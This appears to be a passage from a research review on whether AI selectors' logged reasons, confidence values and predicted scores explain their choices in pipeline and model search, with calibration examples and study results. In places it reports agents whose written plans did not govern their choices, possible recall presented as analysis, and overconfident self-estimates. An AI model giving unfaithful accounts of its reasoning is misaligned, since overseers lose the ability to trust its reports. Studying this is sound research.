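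Deliberately wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons with correct answers. The lowest p-value was 0.20, above the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers set to allow for multiple tests. Missing answers significantly reduced accuracy only on Web of Lies without validation, in both the single-call version (p = 0.0022) and the three-call version (p < 0.0001).

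Finding no significant loss is informative only if the tests could have detected one. Melcer and colleagues calculated that the chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), known as statistical power, was 0.79 for each unvalidated test but only 0.12 for each validated one. The chance that at least one of the four tests on a dataset would detect such an effect was 0.96. The study is therefore good evidence against a large loss across all settings. It provides little evidence about the validated runs alone, and the tests could have missed a moderate loss in any setting.

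The single-call version skips the intermediate critiques, so it also works as a removal test. The critiques made a significant difference in one of six comparisons, improving accuracy on unvalidated Web of Lies (p = 0.0037). On unvalidated Multistep Arithmetic, the single-call version tended to do better, but not significantly.

Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the rewriting mostly improves the format of the answers and adds general working instructions, such as to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", and to be concise enough to stay within the length limit. The new prompts rarely include a lesson from any particular question. Consistent with this, asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any training questions raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Feedback did add something, since the three-call method beat this request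 on Multistep Arithmetic and on Web of Lies without validation. But a critic with the wrong answer key can still detect that a reply is too long. On Web of Lies, a random key would also mark many "unknown" answers as wrong, which may be why wrong keys did less harm there than missing ones.

Another experiment rewrote the prompt 100 times using the same 30 questions with consistently wrong answers. Ordinary training would eventually have fitted the model to those answers, but the rewritten prompts did not make it reproduce them.

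These results all concern the accuracy of the final prompts. The wrong answers may well have changed the critiques and the wording of the prompts without changing how well the prompts worked. The tests therefore show that a critique's correctness had little measurable effect on performance, but they do not show that the critiques had no effect on the edits.

In one case that Melcer and colleagues traced in detail, a false critique clearly did shape the edit. The pipeline had answered "unknown" for all three characters in some Web of Lies puzzles. In this variant, a language-model critic judged the answers without an answer key and wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite answer for every character. The next critique generalised this claim to all such puzzles. The rewritten prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

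The new instruction improved accuracy. When the researchers tested each of the prompt's eight sections alone and removed each in turn, the section with this instruction stood out. The instruction worked because the model answered "unknown" too often, and that answer is rarely right in the dataset. When the critique used the true answers, it had to allow for the puzzles where "unknown" is correct, so the resulting instructions were milder and the model still often gave up early. Someone reading the log would learn why the instruction was added to the prompt but would get a false account of why it helps. On puzzles where "unknown" was often correct, the same instruction would probably reduce accuracy.

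The study used one model and one implementation, and its results varied considerably between runs. Melcer and colleagues also note that research with earlier models found steadier improvement over many steps, so critiques may work differently in other systems.

### Trial history or prior knowledge

In a longer search, a model usually refers to earlier trials in its rationale, for example by writing that a larger reranker helped and a still larger one is worth trying. But the idea may come from the model's training, with the latest trial only prompting the model to mention it. Strand and colleagues' selector kept most of its accuracy without the diagnosis and rankings its rationales could cite, which suggests that cited material is not always essential.

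Ning and colleagues removed the trial history that their agents normally saw, a record of earlier hypotheses, scores and failures that the researchers call "lineage". Ten agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7 but each assigned a different area such as architecture or optimisation, edited a program that trains a small language model. The trained model and its code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training and evaluation could take at most ten minutes each.

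In 200 trials with this history, the agents found 16 valid improvements. Without it they found 3, and none in the last 125 trials. The score (lower is better) fell from 1.0810 to 1.0731 with history and to 1.0774 without. Each condition had only one run, so some of this gap could be due to chance.

To hide the history from the agents, the researchers removed it from the prompt, disabled the tools for reading earlier programs and blocked commands that opened the log files. Blocking those commands mattered because 57.9% of the analysable shell commands in the run with history had read the log files. The agents kept their general instructions and background notes, the current best program and its score, so the comparison tests the value of knowing what happened in earlier trials, not the value of having a good program to start from.

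The history may have been especially useful for showing that the best program was already close to the ten-minute evaluation limit. Agents without the history exceeded the limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for those with it, which Ning and colleagues attribute to the missing record of recent activity. The overruns don't explain the whole difference in results, however. Among trials that stayed within the limit, about 10% were improvements with the history and 4% without. Even with access to the history, ten agents with identical instructions exceeded the limit in 59.0% of their trials, and they still found 10 improvements.

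The ablation shows that history probably helped the search as a whole, but not that any particular hypothesis depended on the trial it cites. Links between trials in the logs are not enough to show that one agent learned from another. Each submission names a parent, the earlier trial whose program it builds on. Of the parent links that the researchers could trace, 83.7% led to a trial by an agent with a different role in the run with history, compared with 89.1% in the run without it. Agents in the run without history couldn't read anything about those trials beyond the current best score, but the software still needed a parent as a starting point. Ning and colleagues therefore treat the links in that run as ancestry and not as a transfer of information.

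A stronger test would keep the history but shuffle the scores between trials. An agent's written reason for a change might be that it extends a successful idea. If the agent proposed the same change when the shuffled scores made that idea look like a failure, the reason would be doubtful.

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, gives more weight to the model's prior knowledge. Li had Claude Opus 4.6 tune conventional prediction models and a small language model over several rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first round, before there was much history to learn from. When Claude tuned the small language model's fine-tuning settings, its first proposal raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points and its second by only 0.3 to 0.5. Separate runs also ended with similar settings. On an image-classification task, two of three runs chose the same values for all 16 settings.

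Neither pattern is conclusive. Claude had read the starting configuration's training logs before its first proposal, so some of the early gain may have come from those logs. Runs can also converge because the problem has one good solution. In the fine-tuning task, all three runs settled on an unusually high ratio between two settings, but so did Optuna, a search program with no knowledge of the machine learning literature.

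Better evidence comes from the task of predicting income from census data. Claude's runs all ended with decision trees 5 to 7 levels deep and moderate values for the other main settings. CMA-ES, a statistical search method, found an unconventional combination that none of Claude's runs found, with trees 8 levels deep, and it scored as well as Claude's best run. Because the problem had another good solution, Claude's preference for conventional settings is more likely to reflect its training.

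The same task also suggests that current evidence affects some choices. Li compared the main system, which examined training logs and detailed results, with a simpler one that saw only past settings and their scores. The data contain about three times as many people in one income group as in the other. The main system consistently found this imbalance and set the corresponding weight between 3 and 4, while all three runs of the simpler system left it between 1.05 and 1.15. Li credits the difference to reasoning about the diagnostics. But the main system could also run its own tests and make several attempts per round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the diagnostics.

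The evidence for better performance is much weaker. The main system averaged 0.9314 and the simpler one 0.9303, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 0.0011 gap is well below the difference of about 0.005 that Li says three runs per system can detect. The diagnostics may therefore explain why the main system chose a different weight without making its model measurably better. Li also can't rule out that Claude remembered good settings for these kinds of problems, in which case it could be presenting recall as analysis in its explanations.

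### A cause that no log entry contains

Even if every reason in a log is true, the log could omit the main cause of a pattern that runs through all the choices. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, one language model worked for ten weeks as the only researcher on a design problem. The task was to build an image classifier from an unusual kind of neural network, and the model tested about 100 hypotheses, changing one thing each time.

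For each hypothesis, the log records an identifier and title, the motivation, the literature it draws on, the exact change, the budget, the result with a short interpretation, and whether the agent kept the change. This is an unusually complete decision trace. It shows that the agent mostly tried small changes to its current best design and never returned to an abandoned one to build on it.

Safdar and Saadeldin trace this preference mainly to a rule in the workflow. After each experiment, the agent had to keep the change if it improved on the best result so far and otherwise undo it. Under this rule, an idea that needs two changes to work is lost if the first change lowers accuracy on its own. The agent also worked on only one version of the design at a time. The agent might correctly write in an entry that it widened a layer because wider layers had helped elsewhere, but it would never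 write that it was considering a small change because the workflow made large ones unlikely to be kept.

Their main evidence is that the agent's behaviour changed partway through. Before the change, 5% of its hypotheses modified the network's code and the rest only adjusted settings. Afterwards, 76% modified the code. The model was the same and the keep-or-discard rule stayed in force throughout, but the researchers had given the agent access to scientific literature, permission to edit code and new instructions all at once. The jump therefore shows that the agent's surroundings shaped its proposals, but not which of these additions did so.

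They attribute the rest of the preference to the model. After a bold idea failed, the model returned to cautious proposals for several turns, even when the workflow allowed another bold attempt. It also kept citing the same well-known papers. The division between workflow and model is a qualitative judgement, not a measurement.

Li's experiments give some reason for caution about how much the rule matters. When Li replaced a similar rule with one that sometimes accepted a worse result, Claude still ended up with the same conventional settings on the census task. This doesn't refute the explanation, because tuning a dozen numbers is much simpler than redesigning a network. Testing it would require running the same design problem under several rules, as Safdar and Saadeldin themselves propose.

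Without any new runs, readers can use the log to compare what the agent said it would do with what it did next. Late in the project, a new attention mechanism improved accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. The next five hypotheses were all variations on it, and all failed. During this stretch the agent repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the next turn, so the plan it wrote down did not govern its choices.

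Once the agent had literature access, every entry had to cite a source or label the idea as the agent's own extrapolation. The number of distinct papers cited rose from zero to more than 24, but the agent may have cited some papers to satisfy the rule rather than because its ideas came from them. The published summary also lists a change that raised accuracy by 2.77 points as discarded. This contradicts the stated rule for keeping changes, and there is no explanation in the summary table.

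Keeping the log may have improved the agent's decisions. The researchers briefly dropped the template to save tokens and say that decision quality measurably declined, though they give no figures. Dropping it removed both the writing of reasons and the notes the agent could read later, so either loss could have caused the decline.

All of this comes from one observational run of one agent on one problem, with no comparison group. Another run might have gone differently.

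### When training rewards only the choice

Training can affect how well a model's written reasons explain its choices. Reinforcement learning samples many responses from the model and makes those with high rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the choice and on a format that requires a reason, every reason given with a correct choice earns the same reward, whether it is accurate, irrelevant or invented.

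Such training can still make written reasoning more useful, because text that leads to correct choices becomes more common. Liu and colleagues trained a model this way, rewarding the selected action and the format but never the reasoning. Their removal test suggests that the trained model made some use of what it wrote. They also trained a version that chose without reasoning, then put both versions through the same further training. The version with reasoning did better on simulated science experiments (34.63 against 28.12 out of 100) and online shopping (42.80% against 38.47% of tasks), but slightly worse on unfamiliar household tasks (91.54% against 92.54%). Even where reasoning improves performance, the written reasons may not be faithful. A reward for faithfulness would have to score something else, such as the checkable prediction that a change manifest attaches to each edit.

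*Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reward to a selector. The system turns each possible design into a string of digits. In one benchmark, a network has six connections with five possible operations for each, so six digits describe it. The selector reads the strings and scores of earlier designs and picks the most promising string from a pool of new ones. During training, the reward depended on whether the selector picked the best candidate and whether it gave its reasoning and answer in the required format.

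The researchers analysed about 2,500 search steps on each of two tasks. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the selector's reasons into six patterns. Early on, the reasons mostly described small changes to designs that had scored well. On the simpler task, the reasons later shifted towards citing specific digits in specific positions that had been associated with high or low scores. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the selector switching from exploring designs to exploiting what it had learned.

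However, Qwen3-8B wrote these reasons, while a separately trained selector, LLaMA-3.1-8B, ran the main searches without written reasoning to save computation. Hu and colleagues call Qwen a "faithful proxy" because the two perform about equally well. On the benchmark's three image datasets, the networks found with LLaMA averaged 94.20%, 72.96% and 46.51% accuracy, and those found with Qwen averaged 94.23%, 73.13% and 46.37%. But random search reached 93.89%, 72.07% and 45.98%. Similar scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that the two selectors make similar decisions, and even if they always agreed, they could do so for different reasons.

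It is also uncertain whether the reasons explain Qwen's own choices. An evolutionary algorithm fills part of the candidate pool with slightly changed versions of successful designs, so a selector will often pick one of these whatever criterion it uses. The selector can then truthfully describe its pick as a small change to a good design, even if that is not why it chose it.

In another of the six patterns, the selector cites digits that rise or fall along the string and interprets them as a gradual or abrupt transition in the network. The numerical order can be meaningful when the digits encode a setting such as layer width, but it is arbitrary when they only label types of operation. Renumbering the operations the same way in the history and the candidates would leave the design problem unchanged. If the selector then chose a different network, its choice would have depended on the numbering,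 even if its reason sounded sensible.

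## Confidence values attached to a choice

Many selectors also log a number labelled "confidence" next to the written reason. Developers use this label for at least three quantities: a margin between scores, a percentage generated by a language model, and a probability fitted to past outcomes. These quantities concern different events, so a reader who confuses them can misinterpret an accurate number.

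### Margins, stated percentages and fitted probabilities

A margin is the gap between the selector's scores for its choice and the runner-up. When the margin is small, slight changes in the inputs are more likely to make the selector choose a different pipeline.

A stated percentage is text that a language model writes, usually because the prompt asks for it, and the prompt's wording determines what the percentage refers to. It could be the chance that a pipeline will succeed or the chance that it is better than the alternatives, and these can differ greatly. A pipeline that solves 30% of a set of hard tasks will fail on most of them, but it may be almost certain to outperform one that solves 10%. If two pipelines each answer 95% of questions correctly, either will usually succeed, but the chance that the chosen one is better may be only 50%.

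"Success" can also refer to one run or to many. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in a particular answer from confidence in how often the model would answer that question correctly. Someone choosing a pipeline needs the second kind. Suppose a pipeline gets a question right in 60% of its runs. The ideal confidence in its reliability on that question is 60%, but the ideal confidence in any one answer is 0% or 100%, because that answer is already right or wrong.

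A fitted probability comes from a record of past outcomes. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts a raw number, such as a stated percentage, into the frequency of success in past cases. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) instead predicts success from a model's internal activity. On three sets of interactive coding tasks, this worked better than methods based on the model's output.

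Fitting requires many outcomes of the event being predicted. In the document example, 500 test questions provide 500 outcomes for the event "the pipeline answers correctly". But a company that chooses a pipeline twice a year gets only two outcomes a year for the event "the chosen pipeline beats the runner-up".

### Calibrated but uninformative

Confidence values are calibrated if they match observed frequencies at every level, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts claims into bins by confidence, then averages the gaps between confidence and success, giving fuller bins more weight:

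ECE = Σ (share of claims in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better for both measures. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly picked success had a higher confidence than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

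Suppose three selectors each make ten choices, and in each case seven of the ten beat the runner-up.

| Selector | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% for all ten; 7 good | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Y | 100% for five, all good; 40% for five, 2 good | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Z | 90% for five, 3 good; 50% for five, 4 good | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

All three have an average confidence of 70%, which matches their success rate. X is perfectly calibrated, but a manager with time to recheck three of its choices could not use its confidence values to decide which three. Y's values identify the five doubtful choices. Z's values are misleading because its high-confidence choices did worse than its low-confidence ones.

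The Brier score distinguishes all three selectors because it combines calibration with the ability to separate good choices from bad. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe the standard way to split it:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate term

Resolution measures how far the success rates of the bins differ from the overall rate. The base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every selector. X has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.21. Resolution lowers Y's score by 0.09. It lowers Z's score by only 0.01, while miscalibration raises Z's score by 0.09.

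A low ECE is therefore easy to obtain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a system can push it towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration can also fail within a subset of cases. If X's seven good choices were five out of five for document search and two out of five for coding, a confidence of 70% would be wrong for both kinds of task.

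Ten choices are also too few to establish calibration. A selector that makes good choices only half the time would make seven or more good choices in about 17% of sets of ten.

Multiplying the confidence values of a pipeline's steps doesn't generally give the confidence for the whole pipeline. Suppose that a retriever and an answering model each succeed on 80% of questions, and that the pipeline needs both to succeed. The product is 64%, but the pipeline succeeds on 80% of questions if both steps fail on the same ones, and on 60% if they never fail on the same one. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with two steps that depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, but the pipeline succeeds half the time if the steps need the same side of the coin and never if they need opposite sides.

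### Topaz's margins

Okamoto and colleagues list the margin for each of Topaz's 30 choices and say it indicates "decision confidence". The largest margin is 0.017, for Response Drafting at a cost sensitivity of 0.5, and several round to 0.000.

These margins are not probabilities, and readers cannot convert them into probabilities without more information. Multiplying every score by ten would also multiply every margin by ten, without changing any choice. The scale also varies within Topaz, because its settings determine how much weight the match score gets. At cost sensitivity 0, Refund Calculation has top scores of 0.662 and 0.657, so its margin of 0.005 is less than 1% of the winning score. At cost sensitivity 0.95, Escalation Summary has the same margin, but its top scores are 0.020 and 0.015, so the margin is a quarter of the winning score.

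Measured scores have a similar problem, because the same margin is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer questions. In the invented trace, A beat B by 82% to 72% on 500 questions. If new questions resemble the old ones, a rough calculation that treats the two pipelines' errors as independent puts the chance that A is really better above 99.9%. With the same percentages on 50 questions, the chance would be about 88%.

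Topaz's formula always makes the same choice from the same inputs, however small the margin. The uncertainty comes from the inputs, especially the skill weights that a language model assigns to each subtask. The results below, recomputed from the published profiles, show the effect of moving weight from tool use to logical reasoning for Technical Diagnosis at cost sensitivity 0.

| Tool-use weight | Logical reasoning weight | Claude's match | Gemini's match | Choice |
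|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (published) | 0.40 | 0.711 | 0.709 | Claude |
| 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.711 | 0.709 | Claude |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.703 | 0.708 | Gemini |

At a weight of 0.20, both models fully meet the tool-use requirement, so Claude loses the advantage that decided the original choice, and Gemini wins on logical reasoning. The extra weight on logical reasoning has no effect because both models already fell short of that requirement.

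The choice switches at a tool-use weight of about 0.205, but the margin is the same at 0.21 as at 0.30, so it doesn't show how close the weight is to the switching point. Every skill weight in this pipeline's task profiles is a multiple of 0.10, so the next value below the published 0.30 is 0.20, which is already below the switching point.

Okamoto and colleagues report no repeated profiling, so it is unknown whether the language model would ever assign that value. A proper test of stability would run the profiling prompts many times, recompute the choice each time and report how often each model was chosen. For this pipeline, each repetition takes seven model calls, one for each of the six subtasks and one that rates them together. Some repetitions should reword the task descriptions, since a developer could have phrased them differently. If Claude were chosen in 40 of 50 repetitions, the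 log could include an estimated 80% chance of the same choice, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

That figure would be a real probability of a defined event, but it wouldn't show that Claude was the better choice, because the profiling model could make the same mistake every time.

### Confidence that decides what gets tested

Some systems record stated confidence and also act on it. *LLaPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates preparing data tables for a conventional prediction model, with steps such as rescaling columns or filling in missing values. A learning agent builds pipelines of these steps by trial and error. At set intervals, or in the adaptive version when progress stalls, the system asks Llama 3.3 70B for one to three complete pipelines, each with a rationale and a confidence between 0 and 1.

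The confidence values influence which step the system takes next. The system weights each suggestion in proportion to its confidence, so values of 0.9 and 0.6 become shares of 60% and 40%. It also tests the suggested pipelines in order of confidence, from highest to lowest, and stops at the first one that beats the current best.

Chang and colleagues offer a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, but the proof relies on their untested assumption that pipelines with higher confidence have higher expected quality. In the prompt, they request only a confidence score "for your suggestion" and don't specify whether it means the chance of any improvement, the chance of being the best of the three, or something else.

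Because of the stopping rule, the log also lacks the results needed to judge whether ranking suggestions by confidence works. Suppose the current best accuracy is 75%, and the three suggestions have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and would reach 76%, 74% and 83%. The system tests the first, records an improvement and stops. The log then shows that the most confident suggestion improved accuracy, but not that the third would have improved it more. Testing all three suggestions in a random sample of cases would show whether those with higher confidence tend to reach higher accuracy.

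The system's overall results can't replace this test. Across 18 datasets, average accuracy was 83.3% with the language model's advice at set intervals and 79.1% without any. The version without advice lacked both the suggestions and their confidence values, so the comparison doesn't show whether ranking by confidence helped.

### Stated confidence against measured success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared agents' stated confidence with results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real programs. Three models from late 2025 attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success once before the work began and again after reading the finished code, which it could not run. In another version, they prompted the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its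 estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score after ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
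| Brier score of a constant estimate equal to actual success | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last row is calculated from the success rates. Using the actual success rate as a constant confidence value for every task would have scored better than the reviewers' individual judgements. The bug-hunting prompt reduced overconfidence, but even its best Brier score, 0.26 for Claude, was worse than the constant's. However, the constant requires knowing the success rate in advance, and it doesn't distinguish between tasks.

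Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT's estimates after ordinary review. This cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration. But the fitted curve is increasing, so it can't change the order of the estimates, and the AUROC would stay at 0.58. Its 95% confidence interval (0.46 to 0.70) includes 0.5, the value for pure guessing. The rescaled estimates resemble those of selector X in the earlier example.

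*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured success more precisely by giving each model 32 attempts at every task. The models worked on a computer's command line, with 100 tasks in one set and 89 in a harder one. They estimated their chances of success from the task description alone. On the first set, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. All three gaps were 2 or 3 points wider on the harder set.

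The models' estimates of their own success varied much less than their success rates. On the first set, the models succeeded 73%, 55% and 42% of the time, while their average estimates, calculated by adding the gaps to those rates, were about 86%, 77% and 80%. On one task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A selector that compared models by their own estimates would have rated these two equally on that task.

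Models commonly seem to state confidence values within a narrow, high range. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three fairly small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics questions. The values were concentrated near the top of the scale even when the answers were wrong.

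Models' confidence estimates don't reliably improve as they see more of the work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All ten were overconfident, and only four were significantly better at separating successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate based only on the step number.

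These studies concern an agent's chance of completing a task. None of them had a model choose between pipelines and state the chance that its choice was best, so they give reason to distrust such a number but no estimate of how wrong it would be.

### Confidence is not a reason

A model may not use its stated confidence when it makes a decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or skip hard questions. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of 10, answering has a higher expected score than skipping only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The models kept answering almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was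 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Across the ten models, this agreement ranged from 12% to 62%.

Barkan and colleagues found closer agreement between models' stated confidence and their decisions. The models could accept or decline coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. However, the stakes never changed, and the analysis estimated each model's attitude to risk from its decisions. Models may follow their stated confidence when the possible gain and loss are equal and fixed, but fail to become more cautious when errors cost more.

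Even if a selector's confidence guided its decisions and was well calibrated, it wouldn't reveal why the selector preferred one pipeline to another. One selector might choose by measured accuracy and another by taking the first option in the list. If both choose well 80% of the time and report 80% confidence, both are calibrated, and their confidence values can't be used to tell them apart. Similarly, Platt scaling improved the calibration of GPT's estimates without changing how GPT had produced them.

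The confidence value also doesn't explain why the chosen pipeline performs well. In the invented trace, the 90% chance that A will beat B could be accurate whether A's advantage comes from its retriever or its reranker. In LLaPipe, confidence can partly explain the choice itself, because it can be the reason the system tested a suggestion first. But the log doesn't show why the language model gave that suggestion the highest confidence.

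## Predicted scores for whole pipelines

Besides a confidence value, a log may include a predicted score, an estimate of how well the pipeline itself will perform. If the selector ranks pipelines by this score, the score is part of the reason for the choice.

### How a performance predictor works

A performance predictor learns from the results of pipelines that have already run, then estimates the result of one that hasn't. In the pipeline graphs of Zhang and colleagues, a text encoder turns the prompt at each node (a model call) into a list of numbers. A graph network updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of the nodes that feed into it. After two rounds, a checker's numbers also reflect the answering model before it and the node before that. The network pools all the nodes' numbers into one list for the whole pipeline and joins it to a similar list for the task. A small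 network then estimates whether the pipeline will solve the task. Averaging these estimates over many tasks gives the pipeline's predicted score.

The training data, FLORA-Bench, contain about 580,000 pipeline-task pairs, each labelled as a success or a failure. The tasks cover coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Two automated design systems, AFlow and G-Designer, produced the pipelines, and the model calls went to GPT-4o-mini.

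Two later predictors use the same data but take more of the pipeline as input. Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2025), in *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows*, added the pipeline's code to the inputs of their Agentic Predictor. Guan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *GLOW*, added a small language model that takes a written description of the graph as input. They first tuned this model on questions about graphs, such as which steps feed into a given step, which raised its accuracy on such questions from 65.9% to 99.1%.

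The table shows averages over the six parts of FLORA-Bench. Guan and colleagues ran all three predictors themselves, and their graph-network figures are for the best of five versions.

| | Graph network (March 2025) | Agentic Predictor (May 2025) | GLOW (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs besides the task | Graph, prompts | Graph, prompts, code | Graph, prompts, written description of both |
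| Accuracy in its own study | 78.1% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy in the GLOW comparison | 77.2% | 77.9% | 79.4% |
| Ranking score in the GLOW comparison | 71.6% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on pipelines from the other design system | 54–61% | 62–63% | Not reported |
| Accuracy on an unfamiliar type of task | 44–51% | 58% | Not reported |

The ranking score, called utility in the studies, measures how much the predicted and true rankings of pipelines overlap. It averages the share of pipelines the two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on. A random order would score about 50%, so GLOW's 74.7% is roughly halfway between guessing and a perfect ranking.

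Even these results are less impressive than they look, because the predictor was tested mostly on pipelines it had already seen. The general-knowledge data from AFlow contain 30 pipelines and 2,400 tasks, with a result for every combination. The predictor trained on a random 80% of these pairs, so it had seen each pipeline's results on about 1,920 tasks before the test. A simple table of past success rates could also rank those 30 pipelines well. The coding data from G-Designer lack results for some combinations, but *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) reports that each of the 1,026 pipelines appears with 14 to 51 of the 57 tasks.

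A predictor can also score well by learning which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that used only fixed properties of software tasks and reached an AUROC of 0.841, comparable to systems that monitor the agent's run. Knowing task difficulty alone doesn't help in choosing a pipeline, because every candidate runs on the same tasks. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) describes a predictor for agents that operate microscopes. It reached 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests but failed to generalise to unfamiliar ones, because much of what it had learned was how hard each test was.

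The last two rows of the table are closer to what a selector needs for a new project. Trirat and colleagues call their predictor's performance in those rows strong, but its ranking scores were only 58% to 60%. The graph networks scored 50% to 58%.

Using predicted scores to guide a search is a more practical test, because the search generates new pipelines as it goes. Trirat and colleagues ran AFlow with different sources of scores. The final pipelines averaged 84.2% with real test runs, 74.4% with the Agentic Predictor and 62.6% with random scores. Using the predictor saved the average of $39.83 per search that the real runs cost. On HotpotQA, however, a predictor trained on general-knowledge questions led to a pipeline with 13.4% accuracy, compared with 16.9% from random scores and 69.9% from real runs. Guan and colleagues report smaller losses on three datasets. GLOW cut search time by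 98.7% and lowered the final score by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the Agentic Predictor.

### Results from 2026

A survey from November, *Multimodal Graph Learning* (2026), still presents the graph network and the Agentic Predictor as the main examples of this approach. Other studies from 2026 address narrower problems. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) avoids the difficulty with unfamiliar tasks by training a separate predictor for each benchmark, which first requires running 2,048 random pipelines on sample tasks. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026) use features of the task, the model and the software around the model to predict success on coding tasks that no agent has tried.

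*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* uses a stricter test than FLORA-Bench. It covers 28,568 pipelines on 26 types of puzzle and puts all pipelines from the same search in either the training data or the test data, so no test pipeline has close relatives from its own search in the training data. The predictor uses readable features, such as the arrangement of the first model calls and the length of the prompts. Code features accounted for 52% of the variation in scores, and adding prompt features raised this to 64%. These figures appear to pool the puzzles, so they may partly reflect which puzzles are easy. When each puzzle was checked separately, only 13 of the 26 met a fairly low standard of predictability, which included a rank correlation above 0.30 between predicted and actual scores.

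The shape of the graph may also matter less than the use of graph networks suggests. *GRADE* (2026) added four measures of graph shape to a simple predictor that used only the number of steps and connections in FLORA-Bench pipelines. The extra measures clearly helped in only two of eight groups.

Language models can predict scores without special training, but their predictions may be useless for ranking. In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the model that designed each pipeline estimate its accuracy. The estimates were off by only 5 percentage points on average, but their correlation with the measured scores was only 0.05. As with calibration, a model that always guesses the average can look accurate without ranking anything, especially when most pipelines perform about equally well.

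Running each pipeline on just 1% to 3% of the validation questions raised the correlation to 0.68 but also raised the average error to 22 points. Combining these few runs with the model's predictions gave a correlation of 0.52 and an error of 16 points. Searches using the combined score did an average of 0.61 percentage points worse than searches using full testing, but used 54% to 83% fewer tokens.

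Agents that design computer hardware have similar trouble. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) reports that they often overestimated their own designs, and that the best agent built an adequate performance model in only 15% of cases.

### What a logged prediction explains

Suppose the selector for the company's document pipelines ranks them by predicted score, and the log records predictions of 80% for A and 74% for B. A's higher prediction caused the selector to choose it, because the selector would have chosen B if A's prediction had been 70%. This explanation remains true even if A later answers only 60% of questions correctly.

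A prediction that played no part in the ranking explains nothing about the choice. The selector in the invented trace chose by measured accuracy, so its prediction of 80% for the next month is only a forecast. Mixed scores need more detail. Wang and colleagues calculate theirs as

score = (1 − α) × predicted accuracy + α × accuracy on the few test runs

and set α to 0 whenever the two accuracies agree within a tolerance. The measured accuracy then drops out of the score. A log that holds only the final score wouldn't show whether it came from the model's guess alone.

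Finding out which features of the pipeline produced the prediction is harder. The Agentic Predictor's text encoder turns each text input into 384 numbers that have no individual meaning. It also cuts off the text after 256 tokens, so an instruction further down can't affect this part of the prediction. A language model asked to explain the prediction might still name that instruction as a cause.

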